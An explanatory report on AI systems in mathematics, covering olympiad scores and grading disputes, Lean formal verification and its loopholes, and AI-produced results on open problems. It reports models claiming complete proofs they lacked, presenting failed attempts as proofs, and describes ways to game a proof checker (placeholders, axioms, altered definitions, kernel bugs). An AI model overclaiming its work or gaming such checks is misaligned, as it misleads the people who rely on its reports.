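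Some errors seem to come from training that rewards a final answer in a box. QwQ correctly found that the solutions to one problem were all the even numbers, but then treated the box as needing a single number and answered 2.

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 said it had no rigorous proof. The models also judged other proofs poorly, even when given the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, which had received 1.2 points from human graders.

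### From silver to gold

Google had already done much better at the 2024 IMO, but with specialized systems. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and that the systems then needed two to three days.

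In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contestants' time limit. IMO coordinators gave the proofs 35 points. Google had trained this version on proofs, given it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. The system also explored several possible solutions at once and combined them.

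OpenAI announced the same score, 35, for an experimental model. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that the model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. OpenAI did not enter officially, and had three former IMO medallists grade the proofs instead. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher than 35, including five with perfect scores.

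Both systems failed on problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The answer is 2,112. Grids with one, two and three squares to a side need 0, 2 and 4 tiles, which suggests a formula of 2n − 2 for n squares to a side, or 4,048 tiles for the full grid. The formula fails for a grid of four by four, which needs only five tiles. OpenAI's model offered no answer, which its developers regarded as progress because models had often presented failed attempts as proofs.

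Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the other five problems were too easy to reveal a new ability. On a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, they ranged from 5 to 25, while problem 6 was rated 50. The year before, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, so by this argument the rise from 28 points to 35 doesn't show that models could now solve harder problems. But each system could submit only one proof per problem, and both proved all five without gaps, a level of reliability that earlier models lacked.

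### What the critics objected to

Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called the results "awfully impressive" but found OpenAI's proofs badly written. On a geometry problem, Google's model gave the kind of classical proof one would expect from a contestant, while OpenAI's model turned the whole problem into algebra and needed more than 300 lines. OpenAI's proofs read like a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances, though Davis and Marcus did not think the model should lose points for this. The bad writing was not a general failing of language models, as the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that graders found Google's proofs clear and mostly easy to follow.

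The criticism of how the companies ran their tests is more serious. In *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl points out that models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which she compares to several students working separately and handing in only their best solution. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 32 independent attempts will include at least one valid proof 97% of the time (1 − 0.9³²), but someone or something still has to identify it. In a test by the group MathArena, public models chose among 32 of their own attempts at each 2025 problem, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 13 points. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang later got five valid solutions from the same model with a more elaborate procedure, though they gave it hints on two of the problems.

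Official grading covers only the proofs. Dolinar said the IMO could not check how much computation the companies had used or whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao refused to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

Unofficial grades are also uncertain because the IMO's marking schemes are not public, so other graders may be stricter or more lenient. Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed this problem online weeks before the contest. The post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. Its author objects that this is no substitute for grading with the official scheme and in consultation with other graders. The author also complains that there were no formal rules for AI entries. A company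 could keep a bad result to itself, although students' scores are published even when they are zero.

### Full marks in 2026

Xiaohongshu and Huawei reported perfect scores for their models at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai, where only seven of the 666 contestants achieved one. The news agency AFP reported that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organizers graded the solutions. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the smallest in a family of three.

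| Year | System | Points | Who graded the proofs, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO graders |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO graders |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO graders |
| 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 42 | Other models, with three former medallists reviewing |

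The perfect scores show that models can solve the hardest problems in the contest. The investor Deedy Das also reported that four other systems each scored 42 points in a private test without official grading. The last row of the table comes from *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), whose graders gave seven points for a complete proof and none for a proof missing an essential step.

The same report supports the warnings about test conditions. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its own developer's program for working through long tasks and 32.0 in AutoFyn's, with no change to the model itself. But the better program did not make up for every weakness, since none of the weaker models solved problem 3 in either program.

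### How one system earned its gold medal

NVIDIA answered the demand for disclosure most fully. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, published the models, the code, the submitted proofs and the computation used. Their system had no internet access, proof assistant or other tools. It worked on each problem as follows:

1. Three versions of the model Nemotron 3 Ultra write 384 proofs between them, following eight different sets of instructions.
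2. Two of the versions check every proof eight times each. The program accepts a proof only if all 16 checks find it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passes, the program sends up to 16 of the best ones back to the models with the checkers' criticisms, and the models write 192 revised proofs. The search can run for eight rounds in all.
4. The three versions grade the remaining candidates from 0 to 7, 16 times each, and the program submits the one with the highest average.

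The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30. It produced the four valid proofs each within 76 minutes of the start of its session. The whole run took about 4,800 hours of processor time across many chips running in parallel. A contestant works alone for nine hours, so the score shows what the system can produce but is little evidence of how efficient it is compared with a student.

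The strict checking rule was important because accepting a faulty proof ends the search, whereas rejecting a valid one only causes a delay, since the system can revise it or submit it later. In a set of difficult proofs from practice problems, the rule accepted about 1% of the faulty proofs and rejected 81% of the valid ones. Accepting proofs that passed 14 of the 16 checks would have let through 17% of the faulty ones.

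Even so, the models sometimes agreed on a bad proof. At the end of the contest, the system's own checks and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both put its score at about 32. Both had given too much credit on the two problems that the system failed to solve. In the practice run, the checkers accepted 25 proofs. The jury gave 23 of them full marks and one 6 points. It gave the last one 0 because a counterexample showed that its answer was wrong. All three versions of Nemotron had checked that proof eight times each and rated it perfect every time.

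## Can models turn proofs into a form a computer can check?

The best models can now turn long proofs, and even whole research papers, into a form a computer can check. In a November 2026 test on 20 papers from one field, the computer accepted every proof, but experts found mistranslated statements in seven of the papers. The computer can't catch such mistakes, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. Nobody seems to have run the test that Davis and Litt worked out for the bet, which requires all 20 papers, from different fields, to be correct.

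### The case for demanding formal proofs

In a 2025 Scientific American article criticizing the olympiad tests, Emily Riehl also argued that people should demand formally verifiable proofs from AI wherever accuracy matters. In her experience, chatbots tended to be right about standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier of research. Every model she asked made the same mistake about infinite-dimensional categories, a subject she is an expert in.

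Riehl imagines a letter from a stranger that contains a supposed proof. A mathematician would have to spend hours checking every line if the proof were in ordinary prose. If it were written in the language of a proof assistant, the program would check the logic, and the mathematician would only need to understand the terms in the theorem's statement.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements of theorems, and proofs. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

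```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

Read aloud, the first line is "Theorem 'swap': for any natural numbers a and b, a + b equals b + a." The second line is "To prove it, apply the theorem Nat.add_comm to a and b." Nat.add_comm is the theorem in Lean's library that the order of addition doesn't matter. Its proof relies on the definition of addition, by which a + 0 is a, and a + (b + 1) is (a + b) + 1.

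The second line is a proof term, an expression built from earlier theorems and the rules of logic. A small program called the kernel works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement. Here they match, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the second line were "Nat.add_comm b a", the term would prove b + a = a + b, and the kernel would reject it. A mathematician would treat the two equations as the same, but the proof needs an extra step that swaps the two sides.

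Proof terms for serious theorems are enormous, so people and models usually write short commands that generate them. The kernel checks only the finished term, so the result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model produced it, or on how confident the accompanying explanation sounds.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Formalizing a theorem takes two translations, one of the statement and one of the proof, and the kernel can check only the second.

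If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. Suppose a text mistakenly says 51 instead of 45, and a model translates the claim into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because x is about 1.46. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the false claim becomes a true theorem with an easy proof, as it would with any other number in place of 51.

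*FaithformBench* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. The translation model Kimina made x a real number, as it should, when given a correct claim with the number 45. When the researchers introduced an error by changing 45 to 51, Kimina made x a natural number, which hid the error that formalization was supposed to expose.

A statement can also come out too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and cannot be proved. A completed proof therefore rules out false statements, but not true ones that are weaker than intended.

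Riehl's reader only has to understand the statement, but that may still take a lot of reading. By Xena's count, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily have assumed so.

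### Other loopholes

Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for a step that the author has not yet proved. Lean issues a warning and then treats the step as proved. A file can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If someone declares Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) as an axiom, Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

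Altered definitions are harder to spot because the statement of the theorem looks the same. If a file defines "prime" to mean "greater than 0", Goldbach's conjecture becomes trivial, because any even number n above 2 is 1 + (n − 1).

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how reviewers can check for these tricks. The command "#print axioms" lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem, including any "sorry" in the earlier results it uses. For a complete proof, it should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

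For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the guide recommends a stricter tool called comparator. The reviewer writes a trusted file with the theorem's statement and a "sorry" where the proof should go. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on match those in the file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. It builds the submitted code in isolation because Lean code can run arbitrary commands on the reviewer's computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes such checks on a proof of 17 million lines. These checks don't establish whether the reviewer's own file states the right theorem.

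The kernel itself could contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Reviewers can guard against such bugs by running several independently written checkers, and a public collection now has 36. Breitner also built a checker with a formal proof of its reliability. Breitner describes the fear that AI agents would exploit such bugs as theoretical, because no agent seemed to have tried it unless asked.

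### How well models translate statements

Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026), in *LeanFlow*, tested their system with GPT-5.5 on statements from a project that had formalized a well-known conjecture in combinatorics. The system got 75.7% of them right by an automatic test. To pass, a program must derive the model's version of a statement from the experts' version, and vice versa. The program may fail to find a derivation that exists, so the true figure could be higher.

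People also make many mistakes when they translate mathematics into formal statements. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which covers university mathematics.

### Books, papers and Fermat's Last Theorem

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues used 30,000 agents running Claude 4.5 Opus to formalize a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. They estimate that the work cost no more than the salaries of a team of human experts.

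A project to formalize a logic textbook needed far more human help. According to *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), experts spent about six person-months on it and directly rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. One faulty definition was for the rule that lets a logician generalize a claim about x to everything, provided that nothing has been assumed about x. The first version left out that condition, so from the assumption that x is even, one could conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the definition because it was precisely stated, even though the rule it described was wrong.

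In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announced the first complete formal proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They followed a published exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof, and a person's only mathematical guidance was occasional remarks about which part to do next. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful attempt used a platform that kept a map of how the theorems depended on each other.

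Individual researchers can carry out smaller projects. According to *EconCSLib* (2026), formalizing one paper in economics and computation uses about a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own results.

### Twenty papers from one field

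Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, came closest to the test in the bet. They took 20 papers on mathematical optimization, between 5 and 43 pages long, and ran a system based on GPT-5.6-Terra on each:

1. The system extracts the definitions, lemmas and theorems from the paper and records which ones depend on which.
2. One agent translates each statement, a second compares the translation with the original, and a third repairs any mismatch.
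3. Other agents plan and write the proofs, starting with the items that depend on nothing else. If they fail repeatedly and conclude that an assumption is missing, they may add it to the statement.
4. The system compiles the whole paper as one project and checks that no "sorry" is left.

All 20 projects compiled. Four experts, two to each paper, then compared the formal statements with the originals. The figures for the individual papers add up to 473 faithful items out of 497, or 95%. (Bai and colleagues give the total as 494, which is the number of files.) Thirteen papers had no errors, and four papers accounted for 21 of the 24 errors. In one unacceptable case, the system had assumed key facts that the paper's proof derives. This makes the theorem much easier to prove, and the kernel does not detect this kind of error.

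The Davis–Litt test calls for papers from different areas, but these all came from a narrow part of one field. Bai and colleagues had also prepared a library for that field in advance, partly by having another AI system formalize a textbook. It is unclear whether the bet's allowance for background reading would cover this preparation.

Even on this more favorable set, the system got only 13 of 20 papers right, counting a paper as failed if any item was mistranslated. At that success rate, it would get all 20 right about once in 5,500 tries. This is far from a pass, though the judges might be more lenient about a minor lemma, and GPT-5.6-Terra is not among the strongest models of late 2026.

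The Fermat proof is far more impressive, but it is weaker evidence of how well models would handle an arbitrary paper. Anthropic chose the theorem, mathematicians had spent three decades explaining its proof, and the agents generated about six billion output tokens. One published success also isn't enough to estimate a success rate. It does show that a model can formalize a long proof even when the existing library has gaps, because the agents built the missing theory themselves.

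The theorems in many papers are still hard even to state in Lean. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* describes an effort by Buzzard's team to formalize the main theorems of recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. By August 2026 they had stated the theorems of about 20% of the papers published there since 2020. Many of the others involve concepts that take a lot of work to define. The amended test leaves out papers that rest on too much unformalized mathematics, so a system could pass it and still be unable to formalize the "arbitrary proofs" in Marcus's 2022 list.

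### What a formal proof is worth to readers

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts in formalization (2026) warn against formalizing everything as fast as possible, because a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. The company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, but the mathematicians already working on that project found the code harder to clean up than to replace. They threw it away and started again, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. In their view, mathematicians want formalization to provide better definitions, connections between fields, and results they can build on.

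This is consistent with Riehl's argument, which concerns proofs that nobody has yet checked. Avigad and colleagues grant that the Lean code mattered for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, because it left little doubt about a result whose prose proof was mostly incomprehensible. Xena mentions three papers in OpenAI's October collection, none with Lean code, that were later retracted over a sign error. Formal proof is most useful for new results whose source readers can't trust, which now include a great deal of mathematics written by AI. But a mathematician who wants to know why such a theorem is true may learn nothing from millions of lines of code, and Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow.

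## Have models proved theorems that nobody had proved before?

In 2026, language models solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, and proof assistants have confirmed the most famous of these results. People contributed anything from suggesting a problem to months of expert guidance. Published success rates range from 2.5% to about 60%, depending on the problems. The famous results are single successes, so they don't show how often models fail.

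### Proofs that turned out to be old

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems that take only a sentence or two to state. Developers like to test models on them, partly because a public website records which ones are still open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that GPT-5 had only found solutions in published papers. The site lists a problem as open if Bloom knows of no solution, even though one may already have been published.

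Finding a forgotten paper is useful but different from proving a theorem, and outsiders can't always tell which a model has done. One supposedly new proof by the start-up Axiom Math also turned out to come from the literature. A model may even reproduce an obscure proof from its training text without searching, which leaves no trace of where the proof came from.

### Ten unpublished problems

The First Proof project avoided this difficulty by using problems whose solutions nobody had published. Tamara Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that she and the other mathematicians on the team took ten questions from their own research in different areas. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could try any AI system on them.

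OpenAI and Google each posted answers to all ten. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google's agent Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Each system solved several problems that the other couldn't, and AI solved as many as eight of the ten at least in part.

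Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that OpenAI had been confident about another of its proofs before experts found it was wrong. The company described its human supervision as limited. But Nature notes that the First Proof team did not officially verify any of the February results and could not check whether people had helped.

Daniel Litt, the mathematician who helped amend the proof task in Marcus's bet, had expected publicly available models to solve two or three of the ten, and found the results better than he had expected. He told Scientific American that judging whether a proof is original is even harder than judging whether it is correct, because "Nothing in math is totally without precedent".

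### Hundreds of attempts at a known price

In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Horváth and colleagues reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their best agent had settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) without human help. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number sequences such as the primes. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, so no expert had to read through hundreds of faulty ones.

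The cost was a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. If that means $300 for every problem tried, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved. This is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but only if it doesn't matter which nine problems get solved. Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new, so a person still has to search the literature.

The same month, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős in combinatorial geometry (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

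### The Jacobian conjecture

Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, posted it on 19 July 2026.

The conjecture is about maps that move points by polynomial formulas. One such map of the plane sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point, with a minus sign if it also produces a mirror image. For the first map, the determinant is 1 everywhere. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

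Claude's map takes three-dimensional space to itself. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place. No map can undo that, because the reverse map would have to send one point to three. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* stresses that one valid counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture.

Anyone who knows calculus can check this result by working out the determinant and substituting the three points. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that someone had checked it in Lean by the next morning. Finding the map was the difficult part, and the map doesn't explain why the conjecture fails. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said one can check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

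Buzzard thought it "a great time to be alive", but did not think that models could yet produce a delicate proof of 150 pages. Such a proof has hundreds of steps, and models tended to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. A month later, Alpöge announced a result with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. Alpöge concluded that one can cover the six-dimensional sphere with patches that have complex numbers as coordinates and fit together by the rules of complex calculus. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who helps to lead First Proof, told Quanta Magazine that the sphere was in some sense the simplest space for which this had been an open question. He also criticized the paper as very poorly written.

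### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can "blow up", which means that speeds become infinite within a finite time. A much simpler equation shows what blowup is. If a quantity u starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to u², then after time t it is

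u(t) = 1 / (1 − t)

It reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and has no finite value at t = 1. Internal friction in a fluid works against such growth, and nobody could prove which effect is stronger.

The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid can blow up while a smooth outside force stirs it. The force stays finite, and the official wording of the problem allows it. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, or roughly a hundred years of work for a single agent. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) puts the computing cost at millions of dollars. The proof came with a Lean version that certifies the theorem.

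At almost the same time, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a closely related result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They too needed a smooth outside force, made considerable use of AI and had their arguments formalized in Lean. As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains, they extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds the flow in stages:

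1. Start with a smooth flow and add a small, localized ripple on a much finer scale.
2. Let the original flow amplify the ripple exponentially. The ripple has almost no effect on the original flow in return.
3. When the ripple has become strong enough to dominate, add a still finer ripple and repeat.

If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time. Earlier work on similar equations needed an outside force that was not perfectly smooth, and Alpöge and Buckmaster removed that requirement.

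### The dispute over credit

Alpöge and Buckmaster had meant to spend longer rewriting the AI's arguments, but released them early because of what Tao called "external events". Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

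According to Quanta, Alpöge and Buckmaster had their Euler proof some days before 23 August, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. This supports their claim to have worked independently, but it doesn't show that OpenAI learned anything from them, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already made the underlying method public. The disagreement is over what OpenAI's staff had heard and when, and examining the proofs can't settle that. Alpöge's employer competes with OpenAI, so both sides have a commercial interest in the credit. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve a share of the credit whichever side is right.

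Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in an October paper that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written proof, according to Torres's summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean proof still proves the theorem without relying on the written one, but it gives readers no reason to trust the written argument, which may take a different route and contain errors of its own.

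### Blowup without a force

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force. This is a stronger result than blow-up under a smooth force, since a force of zero is also smooth. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations. Both proofs relied heavily on AI and have Lean versions.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says experts had expected that the strategy used for Navier–Stokes might work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution exists near the approximate one.

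The same idea works for the square root of 2. A calculator gives about 1.414. The square of 1.414 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly more, so an exact root must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, even though nobody has written out all its digits. Proving that an exact solution lies near an approximate one is far harder for a fluid, but the purpose is the same.

Tao judged the Euler proof readable. The Navier–Stokes paper was "technically human-readable" and its general strategy was clear, but it still needed work to become a properly written proof.

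### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can get. It implies that for every x from 2,657 upwards,

error < √x × ln x / (8π)

When x is a million, the limit is about 550. A computer can check the limit for any particular x, but showing that it holds for every x requires a proof. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½.

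In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis. None of the 650 ideas from its first session worked. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself and raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By Anthropic's account, the copies reviewed the argument, looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution, and Anthropic agreed that the technique could not reach 100%.

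In October, OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of them produced with a single prompt each. One concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros need only lie within a certain distance of the line. Tao called that result the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years", according to TechSpot.

Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which controls, for example, how evenly primes are split among the final digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. According to Torres's summary of Quanta's account, the work involved months of repeated exchanges with Claude under expert guidance.

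The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in total, with no accompanying paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so they did not have to rely on Alpöge's own translation. Dozens of people compiled the code. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file passed Lean's kernel, that the theorems rest only on the three standard axioms, and that an independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on.

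On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. An expert had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had found problems in it, and Vakil added a note saying so.

### Five pages on invariant subspaces

The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator of a certain kind maps some part of its space into itself. For example, rotating three-dimensional space about an axis keeps every point of the axis on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. With complex numbers as coordinates, every linear transformation of a space with a finite number of dimensions, two or more, has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space, which don't count.

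The question is much harder in infinitely many dimensions. One such space consists of the infinite lists of complex numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The operator that shifts a list to the right gives (0, x₁, x₂, …). No list except zero keeps its direction under this shift, so there is nothing like an axis. But a list that starts with 0 still starts with 0 after the shift, so all such lists together form an invariant subspace. The problem was whether every bounded operator on this space has a closed invariant subspace. An operator is bounded if it stretches every list by at most some fixed factor, and a subspace is closed if it contains the limits of its own sequences.

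On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains how the counterexample works. An internal Claude model started from operators on finite spaces that turn every list into zero when applied enough times. It extended such operators from larger and larger finite spaces to the infinite space and took their limit. Assuming that this limit has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

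Part of the idea came from a construction in OpenAI's October release, which Claude read on 5 November, nine days before it found the proof. OpenAI's result was about hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with the given one maps it into itself. Two operators commute if the order in which they are applied makes no difference. An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant ones. OpenAI's construction guarantees some, because it separates the blocks of its operator with projections that commute with it, and the range of such a projection is always invariant. Claude instead linked copies of the same block by small disturbances. The paper credits OpenAI's construction. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

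*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three checkers. It confirmed that the Lean statement concerns the right kind of space, which matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in a more general kind of space in the 1980s. Anthropic lists small differences between the Lean version and the paper, such as a factor of two in one estimate.

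People have made mistakes on this problem too. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but somebody found a gap in their proof within days, and they withdrew it. Enflo made the same claim in 2023, and the Lean proof now contradicts it.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Invariant subspace problem |
|---|---|---|
| Length in prose | more than 250,000 pages, not released | 5 pages |
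| Length in Lean | about 17 million lines | 3,753 lines |
| Shorter Lean version | about 76,000 lines | none needed |
| Explanation for human readers | 265-page draft, incomplete | complete walkthrough by a mathematician |

Alpöge called the prose version of the Riemann proof an "unreadable travesty". The Lean code is long partly because the proof draws on a huge amount of modern number theory, and the code, which depends directly only on Mathlib, had to include whatever Mathlib lacked. But much of the length was unnecessary. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the code to less than half a percent of its original size. They also produced an edition of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with three AI systems, traces the hypothesis back to thirteen statements it does not yet prove.

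Proofs by models can be readable. The invariant subspace proof is short enough for an expert to read in full, and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of it.

### What mathematicians want besides certainty

Buzzard gives a small example of what understanding adds. If someone says that 131 × 137 is four million, a calculator shows that this one claim is wrong, because the answer is 17,947. A person who knows that the product of two odd numbers is odd can reject the claim without calculating, because four million is even, and can reject any other even answer to such a product for the same reason. Mathematicians hope that a proof will give them reasons they can use again.

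In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and build on. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous one without grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a real solution.

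That conclusion depends on what "solution" means. The theorem is proved, whether or not anyone enjoys the proof. Their point about value is harder to dismiss. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes question has little direct importance for practical work such as weather prediction, and that its value to mathematicians lay in the ideas they would develop while solving it. He feared that an AI solution without such ideas could spoil the problem as a source of further progress.

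De Toffoli and Duede also accept that understanding without certainty is not enough. William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces contained major insights but incomplete proofs. Critics complained that such work can become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", because other mathematicians can neither rely on the theorem nor get credit for proving it.

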